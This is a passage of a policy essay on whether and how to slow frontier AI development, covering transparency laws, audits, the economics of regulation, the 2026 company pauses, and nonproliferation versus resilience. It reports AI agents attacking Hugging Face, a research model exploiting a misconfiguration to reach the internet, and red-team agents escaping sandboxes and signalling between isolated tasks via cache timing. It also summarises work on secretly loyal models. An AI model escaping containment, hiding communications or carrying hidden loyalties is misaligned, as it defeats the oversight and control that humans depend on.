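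His reason and the cartel charge are closely connected. A pact that binds only its members lets newcomers overtake them. This preserves competition but may defeat the pact's purpose, because the least cautious company then sets the pace. A law that binds everyone solves this problem but lets officials, and any companies that influence them, decide how fast everyone else may go. Advocates of pacing cannot fully avoid this choice, though a law could reduce the danger by setting public limits with an expiry date.

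Some people who want rules do not want Amodei's company, Anthropic, to shape them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He thinks that letting a handful of companies compete with few restraints, as they do now, is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

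The international step faces even more resistance. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". A country that is behind may see a rule that slows everyone equally as a way for the leader to stay ahead.

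### Laws that make companies show their work

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

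California's law lets a company release a model without waiting for official approval. Each developer writes its own safety framework, so different approaches can compete, and outsiders can check whether a company did what it promised. This fits Postrel's rules very well. To spare smaller laboratories, laws of this type apply their main duties only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds free them from the burden.

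Transparency could lead companies to take more risks. In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. This is a reason to require companies to disclose accidents and precautions rather than how close they are to the next breakthrough. The effect is probably small in practice, because companies already advertise what their models can do.

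Whistleblower protection also fits well with open competition. An engineer who has seen a model misbehave has the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought central authorities lacked. California forbids developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a substantial danger, and it requires large developers to let them report it anonymously within the company. The law makes it harder for executives to hide a problem without prescribing how anyone should build AI.

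Audits are good in principle, but their value depends heavily on who chooses the auditor. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The magazine also reports that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Auditors who depend on a company for their fees have a reason to please it, and if they compete for its business, they may do so by being lenient. These ties do not show that either evaluator has reached a wrong conclusion.

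A single government-picked auditor that could block a release would amount to a licensing agency. Several auditors that companies cannot choose or dismiss, and that publish their findings, would be closer to what Postrel recommends. States could also try different arrangements. thezvi reports that Amodei describes his proposed federal rules as a floor and opposes broad preemption, which would stop states from adding stricter rules. This is welcome, though Anthropic's leaked draft bill took the opposite position.

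### Does the safety movement consolidate AI?

Matthew Petti claimed in Reason in September 2026 that the safety movement is making AI less safe. He argued that would-be regulators, including industry leaders, want to leave AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". He also argued that a ban on uncontrolled research would keep the public from understanding what AI can do and developing defences against its harmful uses.

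This is a strong objection to a single government project, which would probably be secret, whereas outsiders can at least compare today's competing companies. The objection also applies to much of MIRI's treaty, but not to California's law, which requires companies to tell the public more than they otherwise would. Alberto is right that two American companies lead the field, but they got there without a licensing law or a government-ordered merger.

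Petti's argument is stronger when it concerns the companies' own decisions. Anthropic delayed Mythos on safety grounds, and while a company holds back a model, its staff know more about the state of AI than anybody outside. Safety concerns can therefore make AI less transparent without any new law. The remedy may be for companies to disclose more about the models they use internally, which many safety advocates also want them to do.

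Petti supports his charge with "AI 2027", a pair of scenarios that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. In the happier one, the US government puts all the AI laboratories under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. Petti reads this as the clearest statement of what effective altruists want. But the scenarios were forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the same team's recommendations, published separately in July 2026, as a "wish list" rather than another prediction. Petti can fairly say that a forecast in which centralisation ends well may make readers more comfortable with centralisation, but he cannot assume that the team recommends everything in the forecast.

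### Trading one risk for another

Suppose, using invented numbers, that putting AI under central control would halve the risk of loss of control but add five percentage points to the risk that whoever holds that control becomes entrenched in power. People with similar values can then reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how large the risk of loss of control was to begin with.

| Initial risk of loss of control | Reduction from centralising | Added risk of entrenched power | Overall effect |
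|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 points | 5 points | 20 points safer |
| 10% | 5 points | 5 points | No change |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 5 points | 4.95 points more dangerous |

Two people who value freedom and survival equally can still disagree about centralisation if they estimate the risk differently. One who thinks the risk is 50 per cent will see opponents of centralisation as reckless, while one who thinks it is 0.1 per cent will see its supporters as would-be tyrants, because they are asking people to accept a large danger in exchange for almost nothing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi), Mowshowitz traces most sincere disagreements about AI policy to different expectations of how fast AI will progress and what it will be able to do. He adds that people often see only one half of a trade-off.

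In general, centralising reduces the total risk when

(initial risk of loss of control) × (share of that risk it removes) > (added risk of entrenched power).

If centralisation removes half of the risk, the two sides are equal at an initial risk of 10 per cent, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. If it removes only a fifth, they are equal at 25 per cent, the median among the 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety. Those respondents were estimating the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, which is not quite the same as loss of control. Even so, the comparison shows that even a fairly worried person needs good evidence that centralisation works before favouring it.

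Some advocates put the risk from superhuman AI near 100 per cent because they think nobody knows how to make it safe. By their reasoning, a central government project would remove little of the risk, because its researchers would not know how either. Their view therefore supports a ban rather than having a single team build the technology.

The illustration also treats extinction and entrenched power as equally bad. Someone might count entrenched power as half as bad, because dictatorships have often fallen and extinction is permanent. They would then favour centralisation at initial risks above 5 per cent rather than 10. But a ruler with superhuman AI might be much harder to remove than any dictator so far, which would make the two outcomes closer to equally bad.

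Measures that lower both risks avoid most of this argument. Suppose a measure removes a tenth of the risk of loss of control and also takes one percentage point off the risk of entrenched power. The total risk falls by 6 points for the person who puts the risk of loss of control at 50 per cent, and by about 1 point for the person who puts it at 0.1 per cent. Either might still think the measure too expensive, but neither has to accept a new danger in return. Whistleblower protection is a good candidate, because an employee can report either an uncontrolled model or an employer with too much control. Independent audits and accident reports may also lower both risks.

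A centralised system could also be less dangerous if nobody could operate it alone. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system should work only with the permission of several independent parties, each of which sees only the information it needs. A government could apply the same idea to an AI project, which would reduce the danger from one ambitious official, though not from officials who conspire.

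### Advocates who fear concentrated power

Safety advocates have become more worried about concentrated power. Toner says they increasingly include it in their lists of existential risks, and credits Kokotajlo, who was circulating a draft on the subject by mid-2024. They had long discussed AI-assisted totalitarianism, but in her experience it only recently became a reason to doubt centralised solutions. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with MIRI's Malo Bourgon, lists an "unprecedented concentration of power" among the possible results of superintelligence. Nobody appears to have measured how widespread the change is.

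The most detailed work on the subject is "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. AI systems could replace those people, so a leader might seize power with very little human support. "AI-Enabled Coups" also warns of secret loyalties, where somebody trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve everyone. Such a model might pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build. A few people might also get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks.

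To prevent this, they recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. Some of these measures would also reduce the risk of loss of control. An auditor who can find a loyalty that an executive has hidden in a model is probably better placed to find a harmful goal that nobody intended. California's law might not protect an employee who discovered that a model was secretly obeying the company's chief executive, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, serious crimes by unsupervised AI and models that escape control.

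The same concern has changed some advocates' view of a single AGI project. In "Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively guess that merging the Western laboratories would do more harm than good, largely because it would concentrate power. They are unsure, and think it more useful to work on measures that would help whether there is one project or several.

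## Do safety measures slow innovation in practice?

A rule can satisfy all five of Postrel's conditions and still slow innovation if it costs too much to follow. A heavy-handed rule may do little damage if companies would have taken the same precautions anyway. Economists can't observe what companies would have invented without a rule, so the best they can do is compare companies that the rule affects with similar companies that it just misses. Hardly any such studies concern AI, so their results apply to AI companies only where those companies would have the same reasons to act as the companies studied.

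### French firms with 49 employees

A French company that hires its fiftieth worker must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) tracks patents at about 182,000 firms from 1994 to 2007. Larger firms are generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with one drops suddenly just below 50 employees, apparently because firms of that size avoid inventions that would make them grow.

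Firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, so the economists also looked at how firms responded to growth in demand that they hadn't caused, such as the boom in Chinese demand for firms already exporting cars to China. Among manufacturers that exported, a 10 per cent larger market led to about 1.1 per cent more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. Using a model fitted to these results, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the regulations act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent, which would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent.

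The 5.7 per cent estimate depends on the model, but there is strong evidence that the threshold discourages some inventions. Other studies of labour law differ on the direction of the effect. One found more innovation in American states that strengthened protection against dismissal, while another found lower productivity after the same legal changes.

Labour law for small manufacturers differs greatly from safety law for AI companies, but both use thresholds. California's law uses annual revenue, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. A threshold based on computing power is easier to stay under, so developers would probably build many models just below it.

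The French losses were also confined to incremental patents. A firm that will cross the regulatory threshold anyway wants an invention big enough to be worth the trouble, so it will "swing for the fence". Safety advocates should worry if AI companies would react the same way, because an expensive approval for every new model might lead them to release fewer models with larger jumps between them, rather than the small steps that a Kelly bettor would prefer.

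### Apps after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It required app developers to ask permission before using customers' data to target advertisements, and to let customers see, correct and erase the data held about them. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the apps to the law, and find that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. In their model of the market, the GDPR eventually reduces both the use of apps and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

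Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and had probably overestimated the exits. If Google had happened to remove neglected apps in the same months, for example, a before-and-after comparison would include those removals in the GDPR's estimated effect. A control group is hard to find because the law protects European users wherever the developer lives.

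The fall in new apps may matter more than the exits. Many of the apps that left may have had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular, so halving the number of new apps probably loses some successes. Against these losses, NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* notes that European apps became less intrusive, though Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on that privacy.

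The GDPR applied to hobbyists as well as large companies, and a hobbyist whose app earns a few hundred euros a year may give up rather than read the law. Having to write a safety report will not make OpenAI stop making models. The study is therefore much better evidence against rules for everyone who builds a product with AI than against rules for the few companies that train the most advanced models.

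### Nuclear power and recombinant DNA

Critics of safety regulation often cite nuclear power. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s, but eventually cancelled every one ordered between 1974 and 1978. A federal court had ruled in 1971 that officials must examine each plant's environmental effects more thoroughly. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the regulator demanded changes to plants already under construction. Rebuilding part of an unfinished plant is expensive, particularly while its owner is paying interest on the loan.

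But most of the orders had stopped before the accident. Demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year until the oil crisis of 1973 and far more slowly afterwards, while interest rates rose. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. It attributes only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings to safety rules. Regulation could still have raised the soft costs, because regulators' demands can create work for supervisors too.

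*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs fell in South Korea, which also regulated reactors and where builders repeated standard designs. Critics distrust the Korean figures because they came from the industry. If the figures are roughly right, the need for official approval cannot by itself explain why costs rose in America. Changing the requirements partway through a project probably did more harm. AI companies face less of that risk because training a model takes months, while building a reactor can take a decade.

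Safety advocates prefer to cite recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed in 1973 how to copy such DNA in bacteria. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded that year, announced human insulin made by bacteria in 1978. American regulators approved the drug in 1982, and a very large industry followed.

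Asilomar shows that a technology can survive a pause, but the pause and the guidelines still hindered some researchers and affected who won the race to make insulin. Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, to find strict enough containment. Genentech assembled the gene chemically, which the guidelines restricted much less, and made insulin first. James Watson later regretted signing Berg's letter. No epidemic followed, which may mean that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary.

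The 1974 moratorium was also easier to keep than an AI moratorium would be. It covered only a few kinds of experiment, and many of the scientists depended on public grants, so their funders could later enforce the guidelines. AI companies depend on investors who expect them to beat their rivals.

### What compliance with AI laws costs

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with the EU's AI Act or with American state laws on frontier AI. The best-known figures for the AI Act are forecasts from 2021, three years before it became law. The European Commission expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for a high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having it checked, which together come to between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of regulation, calculated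 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The researchers who produced the Commission's figures replied that the think tank had applied their highest costs too widely. Neither forecast covers the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added later.

Compliance paperwork may not be much of a burden for the largest companies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a single framework to address both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It drew on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI already used to manage severe risks. OpenAI gave no cost figures, but reusing existing work is presumably cheaper than starting from nothing. A newcomer would have no such work to reuse, so compliance might cost it more and widen OpenAI's lead.

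### The pauses of 2026

The measures AI companies adopted for themselves in 2026 were far more disruptive than any law so far. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted experiments in which its frontier models could run code or use the internet, and resumed each one only after checking it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning follows pretraining and rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Smaller runs continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

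OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but quantified only part of this. Its systems that watch for dangerous behaviour use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) that they monitor. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats this as a 20 per cent increase in computing during development and predicts higher barriers for newcomers. The increase is smaller, because the 20 per cent applies only to monitored inference. The prediction may still be right, since a newcomer would have to build a monitoring system as well as run it.

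The next stoppage began on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environment, and some escaped. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes how others passed messages between supposedly isolated tasks by manipulating a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load.

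OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed training on 1 October, but without live internet access. Its models now practise on stored copies of web pages. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that a company acting alone would find such a change worthwhile. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) quotes him as saying that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. OpenAI says that training does not need the live internet, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether stored pages produce worse models.

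OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. It stopped the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cited Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back, and acknowledged that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". By then the delay had lasted seven weeks, longer than the two training pauses combined.

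Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. The delay was planned, and the company says no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and says Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

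### Did the pauses slow AI down?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is an increase of about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 or 15 since 2024. No slowdown from the summer's stoppages is visible in these scores.

The stoppages were too short to show up in the index. The table shows how many points a company would lose from each stoppage if it delayed the company's progress by exactly as long as it lasted, with progress running at 15 points a year.

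| Stoppage | Length | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | 2 weeks | 0.6 |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 0.5 |
| Anthropic, from November | At least 6 weeks | At least 1.7 |

Epoch's score for o1, an older OpenAI model, differs by 0.4 points between two editions of the index, so a loss of half a point would be nearly impossible to tell from an ordinary revision. OpenAI had also done much of the work on Astra before the summer. Astra's score cannot reflect pauses that came after its release, and any effect of those pauses would appear in the models of 2027. Even then, one company's delay would not show in the trend if a rival released a better model in the meantime, because the trend follows the best model from any developer.

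Progress might also have sped up without the pauses, in which case they slowed it even if the index stayed steady. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. If that is right, a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

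Internal measurements would give a better answer. OpenAI has published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify the figures. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes they are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

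The pauses probably delayed each company by a few weeks. This is modest evidence that a careful company can stop briefly without falling far behind, but we can learn very little from it about the indefinite moratorium Krueger wants. A company that pauses for 11 days keeps its staff, chips and investors, but it might lose all three in a pause with no end date.

### Can safety speed innovation up?

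OpenAI's stoppages resulted from accidents as much as from caution. If its research environment had been secure in June, it might have avoided both the attack on Hugging Face and the weeks of repairs, so it is somewhat misleading to blame safety measures for that lost time. Anthropic's delay is a clearer example of caution slowing a company down, since no accident forced it.

Safety work can also produce something useful to others. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions. Aghion and colleagues credit Porter and Van der Linde with an older argument that environmental rules can push firms into inventions they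 would otherwise have missed.

The most ambitious claim is that safety pays for itself by making people trust the product. In his September essay, Amodei says Anthropic aims to show that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially". He says that many of the thousands of candidates it has recruited came because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies became more interested in the practice when they heard it was why they had lost the candidate. thezvi likes this effect but points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its principles. The MisAnthropic signatories unintentionally support Amodei when they complain that Anthropic exploits its reputation for safety, since the complaint makes sense only if that reputation has commercial value.

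Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 per cent on the day the company announced the delay. Investors may have been rewarding caution, welcoming the prospect of laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors, or reacting to something else.

The history of biotechnology is similarly ambiguous. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months, and then passed a safety ordinance. Many biotechnology companies later settled there. Clear local rules may have reassured them and their neighbours, but the two universities were also an obvious attraction.

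The GDPR is evidence against the claim that safety rules increase use by building trust. It gave people good reasons to trust apps more, but Janßen and colleagues estimate that it reduced app use. Any gain in trust did not make up for the apps that developers never released.

The companies' own requests also suggest that trust does not fully offset the disadvantages of being cautious. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman acknowledge that the September pause put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and they want common standards so that careful developers do not lose out to careless ones. If caution reliably won enough customers to make up for that disadvantage, OpenAI would have much less need for its rivals to be cautious too.

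## Can dangerous capabilities be handled without central control?

A company can withhold a dangerous model, but it cannot stop other developers from building a similar one. Society can try to keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it, and can also prepare to cope once the capability has spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls this preparation "adaptation" and recommends it as a complement to restrictions on the models themselves.

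A bank worried about AI-written fraud, for example, might want AI companies to make their models refuse to write convincing fake emails. That works only if every developer of a capable model goes along, which usually means somebody has to compel them. The bank could also act on its own by filtering its employees' email and requiring a second signature on large transfers.

### The case for nonproliferation

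Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made the case for limiting access, or nonproliferation, in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, considers their version unusually clear and sets out the usual reasoning roughly as follows:

1. AI is getting better at programming and scientific research.
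2. Sufficiently capable AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new disease.
3. Enough people want to do such things that some of them will try.
4. Nobody can reliably stop them at present, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people.
5. Therefore, governments must prevent widespread access to such AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose handling dangerous capabilities by tracking advanced chips, guarding the parameters of dangerous models, and building in safeguards that make models less useful to attackers.

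Toner accepts everything in this argument except the conclusion. Governments can realistically monitor the most capable models at any given time, because training one may take hundreds of thousands of chips. But a terrorist only needs a model good enough to help him damage a power grid, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner says a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

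She compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nonproliferation would become more intrusive and less effective.

Supporters can reply that even a temporary delay is worthwhile, and Toner agrees. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, she finds that many want only to delay open releases by a year or two and to protect better against Chinese theft. She suspects that some of them talk about terrorists because their greater fear, an AI takeover, sounds less respectable. If so, they are partly to blame for the suspicion they face, since critics reasonably assume that a permanent threat from terrorists calls for permanent controls.

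### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation more firmly. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong.

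Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. This is one of their main arguments, and it does not depend on how fast AI advances. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, so refusing it fails honest customers, while complying may help a criminal. They therefore want the main defences to be where attacks arrive, such as in email filters, browsers and operating systems.

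They also object that relying on a few approved models would create single points of failure, like the paint factory in Manheim's example. In the 2000s a single worm could infect huge numbers of computers because so many ran Windows. If somebody leaks the parameters of a restricted model, a society that relied on the restriction may have nothing else to protect it.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strict controls to specify where the controls would end, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or stop researchers from moving abroad. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later backed down,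 and encryption now protects online banking. The example shows that officials can mistake a protective technology for a dangerous one. But encryption mostly helps people defend themselves, so the example is less relevant to capabilities that mostly help attackers.

Much depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending. Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders usually have the advantage in computing. For years, programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it fails, have been better than people at finding many flaws. Anyone can download them, but defenders have gained more because they have fuller access to their own systems. However, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites in the early years of the internet, and that AI could put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

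Governments have done little about this, which the two authors attribute to the number of people who have to cooperate. Resilience requires legislation, money and coordination among many agencies, whereas a president can quickly issue an order to a handful of AI companies. This explanation also counts against their own proposal, because a plan that needs competent government in hundreds of places may fail where a cruder restriction would succeed. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), which also favours resilience, notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the main American cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

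A person can reject their forecast and still accept much of their advice. *AI is not normal technology* says their policy conclusions may be right for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that if AI is going to be extraordinarily powerful, it is even more important not to slow down defenders while attackers speed up.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner's alternative to permanent nonproliferation is to use the time before a capability spreads. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", and it works like this:

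1. A leading company builds, or can clearly foresee, a model with a dangerous new ability. At this stage, very few developers could afford to build one.
2. Tests of the model show what attackers will probably be able to do later.
3. Companies, governments and other organisations prepare for that particular threat. They might repair software, stockpile protective equipment or plan how to restore services after an attack.
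4. Meanwhile, better algorithms and chips make the ability cheaper, until it is widely available.
5. Attackers then face a society that has had time to prepare.

A society can lengthen the buffer by forecasting the ability earlier, for example by testing whether current models help novices with dangerous tasks, or by briefly delaying the ability's spread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ability spreads nine months after it first appears and that adequate defences take two years to build. People are then exposed for 15 months. If researchers foresee the ability three months earlier and companies delay its spread by three months, the exposure falls to nine months. Paying to build defences faster could reduce it further.

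This is considerably better than either permanent restriction or unrestricted release, but it may not be enough. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short or the defences too difficult, and that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation more dangerous. She would not be optimistic if several threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. Slower progress at the frontier might help even if each buffer stayed the same length, because defenders would have fewer threats to prepare for at once.

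### Defensive acceleration

Bostrom's term "differential technological development" means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a version of the idea in "My Techno-Optimism" (2023), partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto. He calls it d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "differential". Buterin shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but thinks its direction matters as well as its speed.

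He particularly likes defences that people can use without giving a central authority more power over them. A government could improve defence by surveilling everybody, which would count as differential technological development but not as d/acc.

Lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light are a good example from biology. The light can inactivate airborne viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates human skin, so the lamps can run while people are in the room. A school could install them without knowing which disease was coming or who had released it. But the lamps can produce ozone, and they do little about diseases that spread by touch.

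In computer security, memory-safe programming languages have a similar advantage. In older languages such as C, a mistake can let a program write data outside the space reserved for it, which an attacker may be able to use to take over the computer. Memory-safe languages prevent most such mistakes, regardless of the attacker's skill. Rewriting old software in these languages used to be too expensive for most organisations, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists this as a task Claude Mythos Preview can help with.

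Mythos also shows the main difficulty with d/acc. A model that finds flaws for owners to fix can also find them for thieves, whereas a lamp that cleans the air is no use to a terrorist. Using such a model to speed up defence means giving it to defenders first, so somebody must decide who counts as a defender.

### Who got Mythos and Astra?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. This was in effect an adaptation buffer, giving them time to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. OpenAI had started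 a similar scheme in February, offering less restricted models for security work to a limited set of organisations.

| Date in 2026 | Model or function | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | A limited preview group |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations |
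| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vetted defenders |
| 1 September (plan announced) | GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions | A small group of testers |

Glasswing's partners found flaws very quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found when it used an older Claude model on an earlier version.

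Repairs went more slowly. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human experts checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 (62 per cent). Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 (14 per cent). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

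These figures come from the company that sells the model. They are also early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches. Still, they suggest that AI has made it much easier to find flaws, and has helped less with fixing them. That favours attackers for a while, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. Companies fixing their own code did far better. Customers of a separate Anthropic product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Funding overworked open-source maintainers might therefore improve security more than restricting Mythos for longer.

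In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within six to 12 months. OpenAI had announced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Mythos, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) followed within a month, but these announcements do not show that OpenAI's models were as capable as Mythos. Astra is better evidence that OpenAI caught up, because Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, less than five months after Glasswing began. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure danger differently.

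A buffer ends when someone first releases a comparable model without adequate safeguards. Astra's arrival did not end the buffer, because OpenAI restricted that model too. An agreement among the leading companies could postpone an inadequately safeguarded release for as long as everyone able to build such a model kept to it.

### Objections to the gatekeepers

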